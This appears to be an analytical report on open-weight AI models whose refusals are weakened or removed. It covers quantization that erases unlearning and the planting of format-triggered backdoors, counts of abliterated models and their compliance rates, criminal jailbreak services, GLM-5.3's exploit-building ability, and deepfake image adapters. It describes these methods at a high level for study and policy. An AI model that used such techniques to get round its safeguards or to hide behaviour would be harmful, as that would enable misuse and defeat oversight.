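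Rounding can also undo training that changed the weights only slightly. If a developer trains a model to forget some dangerous material and one weight moves from 0.031 to 0.034, rounding to the nearest 0.01 turns both values into 0.03 and erases the change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, using models trained to forget certain texts while keeping their general abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization, so a developer who checked only the full-precision model would have concluded that the method mostly worked.

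The effect on refusals is less dramatic and depends on how the weights are rounded. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several common methods and found that quantization can weaken a model's safeguards. Some methods use sample text to decide which weights to preserve most accurately, and the choice of text affected the result. They also propose repairing the damage by adjusting a small number of weights, but this helps only if the person who makes the copy does it.

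An uploader can also exploit the rounding deliberately. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues trained models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after conversion to GGUF. They kept each weight within a range that would round back to the harmful version. In their tests on insecure code, the full-precision and converted copies differed by up to 88.7 percentage points. A hub that scanned only the 16-bit upload would miss the problem.

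SentinelLABS worries that so many servers running the same format could share the same flaw. That concern is fair for the software that reads the files, since one bug in it could affect nearly every host. Flaws in the weights would be less widely shared, because a Llama model and a Gemma model in Q4_K_M format have no weights in common. The concentration also makes testing easier, because a developer who tested its model in Q4_K_M as well as at 16 bits would cover the format found on nearly half of the exposed hosts.

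Such a test needs to be fairly large to detect a modest change. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 93% needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

harmful prompts for each version. A developer can easily afford that for one or two official copies. Testing all 28,531 conversions of Qwen in the same way would take about 63 million replies, and the people who upload them have no obligation to test even one.

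## Models with their refusals removed: how many there are and who uses them

Many people deliberately remove a model's refusals, though quantization can also weaken them by accident. Anyone with the model's weights can remove refusals by training it further or editing the weights directly. Published counts of models with their refusals removed range from about 600 to more than 15,000, and some later counts are lower than earlier ones. Most of the differences come from how researchers searched and what they included.

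### Searching by name and by family

The simplest way to find these models is to search for the words their makers use. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and variants of "abliterated". "Abliterated" usually describes a model whose weights somebody has edited so that it stops refusing. After excluding image generators and other models that don't write text, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

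The keyword search can wrongly include models that haven't had their refusals removed. One of the terms was "roleplay", which also finds storytelling models that still refuse dangerous requests. Another was "freed", which matches the name of FreedomIntelligence, an academic group known for medical models. This is probably why the group is among the accounts with the most repositories in the data. The search also misses models that have had their refusals removed if their names and descriptions contain none of the search terms.

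Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find those hidden models through their links to other models and training data. If someone fine-tunes a model on a collection of harmful answers and writes nothing about its safeguards, the model's page may still name the dataset, and a researcher who knows what the dataset contains can guess how the model behaves.

They collected 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face, with data up to July 2025. They linked each model or dataset to the ones its makers had built it from, and trained a classifier on the resulting network. It works in three steps:

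1. Software converts the description and declared parents on each page into a list of 4,096 numbers. Pages with similar content get similar lists.
2. The classifier combines the lists of a model's neighbours in the network. For a model *v* with neighbours *u*, the result is *h*′ᵥ = Σ *α*ᵥᵤ *W* *h*ᵤ, where *h*ᵤ is a neighbour's list and *W* is a table of numbers that the classifier learns. The shares *α*ᵥᵤ add up to 1 and set how much each neighbour counts.
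3. A final layer converts the result into two probabilities, "censored" and "uncensored", and the classifier picks the larger.

A simplified example uses one score per neighbour instead of thousands of numbers. Suppose a model with an almost empty page has two neighbours: a dataset of harmful answers with a score of 0.9 and an ordinary base model with a score of 0.1. If the classifier gives them shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the model's own score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and it gets the label "uncensored".

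Lin and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,218 models of each kind and 171 datasets. In tests on labelled models that were not in the training data, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. It then labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

Those tests were easier than the real task. The uncensored examples came from a directory of such models and from pages tagged "uncensored". The censored examples came from companies and non-profit organisations whose pages mentioned safety training. A classifier could score well by learning to tell a hobbyist's page from a company's. People had also labelled the examples by reading descriptions, so the examples can't have included many models with missing or misleading descriptions, which the method was meant to find.

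The classifier also had little chance to find models that keywords miss. Of the 17,104 candidates, 15,732 came from searching the hub for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The remaining 1,372 came only from other sources, such as the directory. Even if all of those were uncensored, the keyword searches had already found at least 10,226 of the 11,598 uncensored models (88%).

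The classifier was more useful for removing false hits. It must have rejected at least 15,732 − 11,598 = 4,134 of the keyword results, or 26%. A count that relies on keywords alone may therefore be too high by a similar amount, though the two studies used different terms. Neither study examined the rest of the hub, so both could have missed safety-removed models whose names gave no sign of the change.

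### What each total includes

Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by its member station WYSU. The two counts used the same method. The other totals cover different kinds of model.

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
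| 2024 | about 600 | Models listed as "abliterated" (WYSU) |
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any (Lin and colleagues) |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching 18 search terms (Sokhansanj) |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | Models listed as "abliterated" (WYSU) |
| September 2026 | over 15,000 | One public catalogue of edited and retrained models, with all their quantized copies |

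The tenfold rise between the first and fourth rows is the best evidence of growth. The hub as a whole grew much more slowly, from 1.88 million models in August 2025 to 2.96 million a year later. NPR's reporter attributes the rise to new software that automates the editing and requires almost no skill. But the word "abliterated" was new in 2024, and part of the rise may come from people using it for models they would once have called "uncensored".

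Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases from Mistral or from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and nobody had removed anything from them. The most downloaded, with 20 million downloads, is the original release of Mistral 7B, which its French developer published without any moderation built in. Together the seven had 72.6 million downloads, around 40% of the list's total of about 179 million. The average across the whole list was 15,461 downloads per model.

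Quantized copies inflate the count of models even more. The list contains 8,647 compressed models, almost all of them quantized copies, and 2,951 others, so compressed models make up about 75% of the total. Of the models whose origin Lin and colleagues could establish, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging and only 548 from editing the weights to remove refusals. The last figure is lower than NPR's count of about 600 for the year before, but the number of edited models almost certainly didn't fall. NPR's count probably includes quantized copies with "abliterated" in their names, which Lin and colleagues put in a separate group.

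Quantized copies are common in Sokhansanj's data too, where 53.5% of repositories contain GGUF files. A single account hosts 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total.

The catalogue's figure of 15,000 has the same problem. An increase from 6,000 in May to 15,000 in September would mean more than 2,000 new models a month. Sokhansanj's data show roughly 500 a month in mid-2025, counting only models from an identifiable family. The pace may have risen since then, but the catalogue also includes fine-tuned and repackaged models, and this wider scope probably explains much of the difference. If 54% to 75% of its entries are quantized copies, as in the two studies, it contains roughly 3,800 to 7,000 different models.

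Even 15,000 models with their refusals removed would be only about 0.5% of the hub's model repositories, but a user needs only one that works.

People seem to remove refusals from whichever models are popular. Among the repositories that Sokhansanj could assign to a family, Llama's share fell from 66% of those created before March 2025 to 45% of those created between March and September. Qwen's share rose from 17% to 32%, and Gemma's from 4% to 12%. Ordinary derivatives also shifted from Llama to Qwen in the same period.

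### How often modified models comply

A label such as "uncensored" shows what the uploader intended, but the model may still refuse. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 prompts that a safe model should turn down, including a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. GPT-5 sorted the replies into categories, and Sokhansanj counted a model as complying if it gave at least a partial answer. On average, modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and unmodified ones with 19.2%.

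The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two averages depend on some debatable choices. Of the 50 prompts, 24 relate to Chinese regulations. Some of these would be harmful anywhere, such as a request for a hiring system that penalises Uyghur applicants. Others ask for things like a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and few people outside China would call a model unsafe for writing one. Compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75%, but only three prompts were of this kind.

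The results also depended on which model judged the replies. Sokhansanj checked 300 sampled replies for whether the model had complied. GPT-5's judgments matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of them, and Llama 3.3's matched on 68.3%. An earlier draft of the study, which used a less accurate judge than GPT-5, put the modified models' average compliance rate at 74.1%.

Compliance also varied among the five unmodified models. A small Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%.

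Two other tests found similar gaps. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful prompts to 106 models and searched the replies for 227 stock refusal phrases. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs. The test covered nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism.

| Test | Modified or uncensored models | Ordinary models |
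|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 80.0% of prompts (20 models) | 19.2% (5 models) |
| Lin and colleagues | 69.3% (84 models) | 23.1% (22 models) |
| Hadley | 89% and 100% (2 models) | not given separately |

A search for stock phrases can count a full answer with an apologetic opening as a refusal, and gibberish as compliance. The two averages of 80.0% and 69.3% may therefore differ partly because of the scoring. Lin and colleagues' results by type are more useful because they compare models with their own base models. Edited or retrained models complied with 68% to 78% of the prompts, compared with 13% to 21% for their base models. Quantized copies of models that were already uncensored complied at about the same rate as the originals, 68% compared with 72%.

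In Hadley's pilot, compliance across all the models was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Removing a model's refusals therefore adds less than it appears to, because a person willing to lie can already get many answers from an ordinary model.

#### Differences by size and family

Sokhansanj concluded that a model's size made no systematic difference to its compliance. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth of the 20, ahead of many larger ones, and a 5-bit quantized copy ranked second. Modified Llama models were among the least compliant, while several modified Qwen models were among the most, even though the unmodified Qwen models refused more than any others.

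These comparisons are weak. With one reply to each of 50 prompts, a model that complies 80% of the time has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.057,

so its measured score could easily be 11 percentage points too high or too low. Many neighbouring places in the ranking could swap if Sokhansanj ran the test again.

The sample also doesn't match the models on the hub. Llama is the most common family in the full dataset, but only three of the 20 modified models tested are from that family, while ten have "Qwen" in their names. The most common size in the dataset is about 8 billion parameters, but the smallest model tested had 14 billion. The result for size therefore applies only to models between 14 and 70 billion parameters, with a single model at the top of that range, and leaves out the sizes that fit most easily on home computers.

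### Effects on other abilities

Sokhansanj found few signs that removing refusals makes a model much less capable. If it did, safety-removed copies would be less of a concern. About 0.6% of the modified models' replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced neither. Sokhansanj concluded that people can remove refusals without giving up capability.

That goes further than the test allows. The test measured whether a model would answer and whether the answer made sense, but not whether it was correct. Confidently worded instructions that would fail in practice count as full compliance. Lin and colleagues asked two language models to rate how harmful each reply was. This method has the same weakness, since neither model could run the code or test the advice.

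Hadley is more cautious about the largest models, where removing refusals has uncertain results and often hurts performance. Researchers have, however, managed targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Hadley also cites an experiment from July 2026 that looked for side effects in a task unrelated to safety. The experimenter gave the original and edited versions of two models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, the same information about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange. Each version predicted whether each share would rise or fall, every week for 18 weeks. The models made 21,600 predictions and refused none, so any difference between an original and its edited version had to be a side effect. Three differences appeared in both families.

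This is good evidence that the editing changes more than refusals. It doesn't show that the edited models are worse at writing code or explaining chemistry, which would matter more for misuse. A useful test would give the original and edited models difficult but harmless tasks in the same fields, since both would attempt them.

Removing refusals may also change a model's manner. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counter-terrorism research centre, told NPR that some edited models respond with cheerful enthusiasm to talk of building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on somebody with no other social contact. His account is an impression from watching the models, and WYSU's report gives no figure for how often this happens. Ordinary chatbots can also be too agreeable, so a fair test would compare the edited models with them.

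### Apps, forums and criminal services

Lin and colleagues also looked for the models in use, in three places.

- **Web apps.** They began with 853 apps that advertised uncensored services and kept 188 after checking them. They could identify the models behind 65 of these, and 52 used at least one model from their list. Of the 52, 37 offered NSFW role-play, which is often sexual, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.
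- **Open-source programs.** On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they found 229 programs that used the models. Most were for harmless purposes and ran on the user's own machine. The authors classed 14 as malicious, 11 of them for NSFW role-play and 3 for NSFW storytelling. One of the 14 imitates Hitler and readily answers racist prompts.
- **Criminal forums.** A search of three forums produced 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 of the models. Twenty promoted an application. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a private one.

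The paper classes all NSFW role-play as a malicious service. Some of the role-play found did involve child abuse, but the category also includes fiction written by and for adults, which is legal in many countries. Excluding NSFW role-play, at most ten of the web apps are clearly aimed at crime, and some of those may serve professional security testers.

An app's use of an uncensored model doesn't show that its customers rely on that model, since about 71% of the 52 apps also offered ordinary or closed models. Because the list includes models that never had safeguards, an app that runs an old Mistral release can count as using an uncensored model.

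Little of this activity would appear in public traffic data. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. The apps presumably rent their own machines or use hosts that publish no figures.

A hub's own records would not cover every copy either. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models, or 33%, on at least one of five other platforms. Of these, 1,670 were on China's ModelScope, although Sokhansanj says the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. If Hugging Face took one of these models down, a copy would often remain elsewhere.

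Criminals also use models that still have their safeguards. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study of 212 criminal AI services, identified eight models behind them and 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of public models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes some criminals using uncensored or custom-built models and others bypassing the safeguards of legitimate ones. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminals sell modified AI on BreachForums*, some of the chatbots sold in criminal forums for up to $5,000 are ordinary models with special instructions. Buyers may believe they are getting a new model, but the weights are unchanged, so these chatbots don't count as safety-removed models.

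### Why people want them

Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones that look similar. A novelist may need help writing a convincing murderer, and a security tester may need working attack code to check a client's system. Hugging Face's staff had this problem when closed models refused to analyse code from an attack on the company. WYSU reports that police can use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

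Others object to refusals on principle. The developer of a popular tool for removing them told NPR that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". On this view, a model is like a search engine, and criminals' use of it doesn't justify restricting everyone else.

NPR also found signs of criminal and extremist interest. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. These cases show that some criminals and extremists know about the models, but not how many use them or whether the answers helped.

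Hadley argues that terrorists have good reason to adopt models with their refusals removed, because these models are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and running one on a private computer leaves no account or log for anyone to inspect. Sceptics have pointed out that terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple and adaptable technology, and have concluded that AI will change less than people fear. Hadley accepts most of their argument but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley still supports publishing weights, but wants developers to test before release how easily others could remove a model's refusals.

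There is little evidence of how many terrorists have used such models, though the argument explains why the models would suit them. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. Together, these are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many involved a model with its safeguards removed. NPR's reporter notes that people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence, so we can't assume that all the recorded cases involved removed safeguards.

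Download counts don't show how often these models are used for crime. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single popular Qwen model. If one in a thousand of the 43.1 million was for a crime, there were about 43,000 criminal downloads, but if the rate was one in a million, there were about 43. The data fit both rates equally well, because a fraudster and a security tester may download the same file. Sokhansanj adds that some developers require users to log in before downloading the original model, but people who republish a modified version often don't, so even the hub may be unable to identify the account that downloaded it.

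The same data are also weak evidence of which versions people run. Quantized copies make up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and Sokhansanj infers that most users prefer full-precision models. Yet 72% of the models on exposed Ollama servers were in a 4-bit format. Sokhansanj's method treats any repository without a quantization label as full precision, and Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from Ollama's own library. Either could hide a large amount of home use.

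The programs on GitHub are the best evidence for ordinary motives, since Lin and colleagues found no purpose they considered malicious in 215 of the 229. But people who publish code under an account name are unlikely to be planning a crime, and people who advertise on a criminal forum are unlikely to have ordinary motives, so each sample mostly reflects where the researchers looked. A survey of people who download these models would reach more of the users between these two groups, though those with criminal plans would have every reason to lie or not to answer.

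## One release followed: GLM-5.3 and its modified copies

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, is a good case for tracking how soon modified copies appear after a release and what happens to them, which a count of safety-removed models at a single moment can't show. Journalists, rival developers and government testers all watched it closely from August 2026, and few other releases have as full a public record.

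### When the weights became public

Z.AI published the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US testing centre, finished its assessment on 8 July and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which use a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner never intended, such as handing over files.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

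Sources disagree about when the weights came out. Interconnects lists 4 September, but other entries on the same page show that this is too late. The page gives a model its first adoption score seven days after release. K2-Horizon, also listed under 4 September, had no score yet, so the page's data must run no later than 10 September. GLM-5.3 already had a seven-day score, so it was public by 3 September at the latest.

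According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the weights came out in August, and on Monday 31 August a startup announced a product built on GLM-5.3. Z.AI's two weeks ended on 28 August, so the weights probably came out on or very close to that day.

Z.AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in early September. Few of those can have been complete copies that somebody ran. The model has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 GB at 8 bits each, so that many full copies would total about 309 million gigabytes. Hugging Face counts requests for a small settings file as downloads, and many of the requests probably came from software that fetched or checked only that file.

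The page also listed 37 quantized copies and 3 fine-tunes. Even at 4 bits, the weights take up about 377 GB, so nearly everyone who uses GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware or a hosting service.

Z.AI had also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Interconnects dates that release to 26 August. Z.AI was still holding back the larger model then, so anyone who wanted a downloadable model of the same generation probably didn't have to wait the full two weeks.

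### How capable the model is

Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training. The company writes on its model page that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". In a timed test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.2 completed 39. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another group with enough money and skill could have attempted similar training privately. Testing a downloadable model on release day therefore doesn't establish the limit of what later versions built from it will be able to do.

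The most widely quoted outside test came from a competitor, Anthropic, which published its analysis on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted in April to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In the main test, each model tried to build a complete exploit for known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a detailed summary of the results.

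Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. The attempts were probably not independent, either. The benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from five bugs that it exploited every time or from many more that it exploited occasionally. The result shows that the two models are close but not which is better.

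On a harder test of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. In a separate session, one researcher had GLM-5.3 search for bugs in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainers.

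Other testers used the same benchmark and got very different numbers, mostly because they scored it differently.

| Tester | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Partial credit, combined over several rounds | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |

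The figure for Mythos 5 comes from a news report by Baptista and Chen. The results depend as much on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with as on the scoring. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier, while Z.AI and CAISI compared it with newer ones. Allowing for this difference, the results agree fairly well. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the best American models in cyber ability, and the most capable open-weight model in that field so far.

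In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October, two months after the weights became public, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

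### Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards

Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Simple techniques got past the model's refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and they estimated that an experienced team could remove the refusals for about $1,200 in computing. They report that the same attacks all failed against Claude. But two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic's service doesn't offer, so only one allowed a direct comparison of how the models behave.

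Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival. Vonk points out that the analysis omits Z.AI's two-week delay and ends with a call for governments to test the model's successors. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI, which has no product to sell, also found a large advance. The interest is a better reason to be careful with the word "meaningful" than to doubt the measurements. Z.AI did train the model to refuse, and the refusals stop someone who asks directly but not someone who makes a modest effort, as most serious attackers would.

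Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities. Boudier (2026) makes this case in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, drawing on Hugging Face's experience in July, when closed models refused to help its staff analyse an intrusion. Investigating an intrusion means giving a model large amounts of real attack code, which looks much like preparing an attack. Boudier advises companies to set up an open model before they need it. But the staff had managed with GLM-5.2, so the episode is a better argument for open models in general than for any particular increase in their ability to attack.

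### A company sells a version that doesn't refuse

A US startup called Abliteration announced the product on 31 August. If the weights came out on 28 August, the company took only three days. It said it had removed GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping the model's reasoning and programming abilities. It offered the result for offensive security work, simulated attacks on a client's own systems and testing AI agents.

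According to 商傳媒, the company still keeps its models from producing text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and the models can't make images or video. The company seems to be targeting developers who find the safeguards on mainstream models too cautious.

Critics objected to an ordinary American business selling such a model. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that US companies were commercialising dangerous abilities without any regulation. An investor who hosts an AI podcast predicted that a grey market would supply companies with models stripped of their safeguards. No federal rule prohibited the sale, and no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary scheme in August under which the main developers submit new models for safety checks before release, but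 it didn't cover open models.

If the startup runs the model on its own servers, it can log requests like any other hosting service and cut off a customer who seems to be attacking a hospital. But it has no duty to tell Z.AI anything, and the model won't appear in the hub's family tree if it stays on those servers.

### Which copies Hugging Face removes

Within days of the release, anyone could also download modified versions of GLM-5.3, according to Vonk. In early October Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had described as having its refusals removed "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar models still on the site in November. The uploader of the removed model had another GLM-5.3 copy without refusals, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader offered one "built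 for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

The hub's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is hard to say whether a model without refusals was "designed" for these purposes, because it also has lawful uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. On this reading, the policy covers only models built for attacks, and most models without refusals may stay on the hub.

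Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished model to everyone. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, similarly complains about frontier abilities reaching anyone "regardless of intent". Even Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped show how refusals can be removed, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

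How much Woodward's distinction matters depends on the model. Someone who can afford to run a model with 753 billion parameters can probably also afford to remove its refusals, so a finished copy of GLM-5.3 saves a well-equipped group little money. It helps people who can rent the hardware but lack the skill to edit a model. For a small model that fits on a laptop, removing the refusals is the only real obstacle, and a finished copy eliminates it, although a small model is also much less useful for an attack.

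The removal in October is consistent with a rule against models whose pages advertise them for attacks. Moderators can apply such a rule by reading the page, but uploaders can easily get round it by changing the description. The remaining copies also show that the hub hasn't applied it consistently.

A rule based on behaviour would depend on how a model responds to requests for malicious code. The uploader whose model Hugging Face removed claims that the remaining GLM-5.3 copy refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, which is plausible because Anthropic's own edited copy refused between 2% and 12%. But such a rule would cover nearly every model whose safeguards have been removed, including those that novelists and security testers use. Depending on the threshold, it might also cover the original GLM-5.3, which complied with most of the harmful requests in Anthropic's tests once the researchers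 used one of their simple techniques.

The hub could also take ability into account by testing each powerful original once and applying stricter terms to safety-removed copies of the few that can build working exploits. This would not affect the thousands of small models that add little to what an attacker can already do. But it would depend on uploaders naming the true parent model, and an uploader could leave that label blank to avoid the stricter terms.

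None of these rules affects copies people have already downloaded, and a model that Hugging Face removes can remain on mirror sites that report no statistics.

### Looking for GLM-5.3 in real attacks

By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the ATOM report, pointed this out in a reply to Anthropic. He saw it as weakening the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

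How much the absence of known attacks proves depends on how likely an attack is to be noticed and traced to the model. Suppose a share *p* of attacks that use GLM-5.3 become public with the model's name attached. The chance that none of *N* attacks does so is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ,

which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3 ÷ *p*. If the share is 10%, a complete absence of reports would be surprising after about 30 attacks. If it is 1%, there could have been almost 300.

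The true share is probably low for ordinary intrusions, since victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used. Investigators might identify the model if the attacker named it in a script, police seized the attacker's machine, or a hosting company matched its logs to the attack. Companies can also take weeks to discover a break-in, so some attacks from September might not have been discovered by 6 October. Lambert's point is much stronger against predictions of sudden, spectacular damage. An attack that shut down a power grid would be investigated intensely, and nobody had reported such an attack involving GLM-5.3.

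Seven weeks later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

The timing fits several models equally well, including GLM-5.3, whose weights came out just before the rise began. Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open models in the last week of August, according to Interconnects, and "cheap open models" could describe any of them. The phrase also doesn't distinguish original models from copies with their safeguards removed. Some of the attackers used resold access rather than downloadable weights.

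The agency's description of the attacks is more informative than their timing. It said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. GLM-5.3 stands out for building exploits, including for previously unknown bugs, and ordinary precautions such as installing updates wouldn't stop exploits of that kind. The attackers therefore seem to have used AI mainly for routine work that less capable open models could also do. This is some evidence that GLM-5.3's special abilities didn't play a large role in the first three months, though a skilled group using unknown bugs would also be the hardest for the agency to detect.

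### What Z.AI could see

After the end of August, Z.AI could see much less of how the model was used. Before then, it controlled all access and could in principle examine every request. A request might involve work like that of Anthropic's researchers, who had GLM-5.3-Flash turn a known Chrome bug into a working attack. The run took eight hours of computing and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. On Z.AI's own service, such a run would appear as eight hours of suspicious activity under one account, but Z.AI would see none of it if the run used a downloaded copy.

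| Period in 2026 | What Z.AI could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to about 28 August: access through Z.AI only | Accounts and requests on its service | What users did with the answers elsewhere |
| From about 28 August: public weights | Hugging Face's download count and declared derivatives | Who ran the model, and private derivatives |
| From 31 August: sale of a version without refusals | The startup's announcement | The startup's customers and their requests |
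| September to November: modified copies on the hub | Model pages and the uploaders' claims | What downloaders did with the copies |
| Early October: one copy removed | That the page had gone | How many people had kept the files |
| November: official report of more attacks | The published description | Whether any attacker used GLM-5.3 |

Z.AI could have improved parts of the middle column. It could have paid for Hugging Face's request records to learn more about downloads from its own page. It could also have searched its own service for the attack methods described in November. A match would show that some attackers were Z.AI's customers. If there was no match, the attackers might have been using downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 or another developer's model.

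## Image adapters made to depict real people

The pages of GLM-5.3's modified copies reveal little about how people use them, but an image adapter's page often reveals more. Many of these small add-on files are made so that an image generator can reproduce one person's face and body. If an uploader names such a file after an actress and tags it "sexy", its purpose is fairly clear. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used names, tags and descriptions to count these files on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site where people share image models.

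### The 34,439 "Celebrity" models

The researchers collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each, and 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters. An initial check showed that nearly all were made to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers treated the whole set as deepfake models. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, so they could not measure how realistic or sexual the pictures would be.

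The tag also covers people who are not film stars. Over 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person depicted to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. In total, 2,804 accounts uploaded the models. Half of the accounts had shared one model each, and one had shared 975.

The researchers also searched both sites for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They removed copies and files that were rarely downloaded, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They classed 2,081 as deepfake models, 1,884 of them on Civitai. In this smaller sample, 96% of the people depicted were women. Only about a fifth of the models in the full "Celebrity" set had a "female" or "male" tag, but nearly 99% of those tags were "female".

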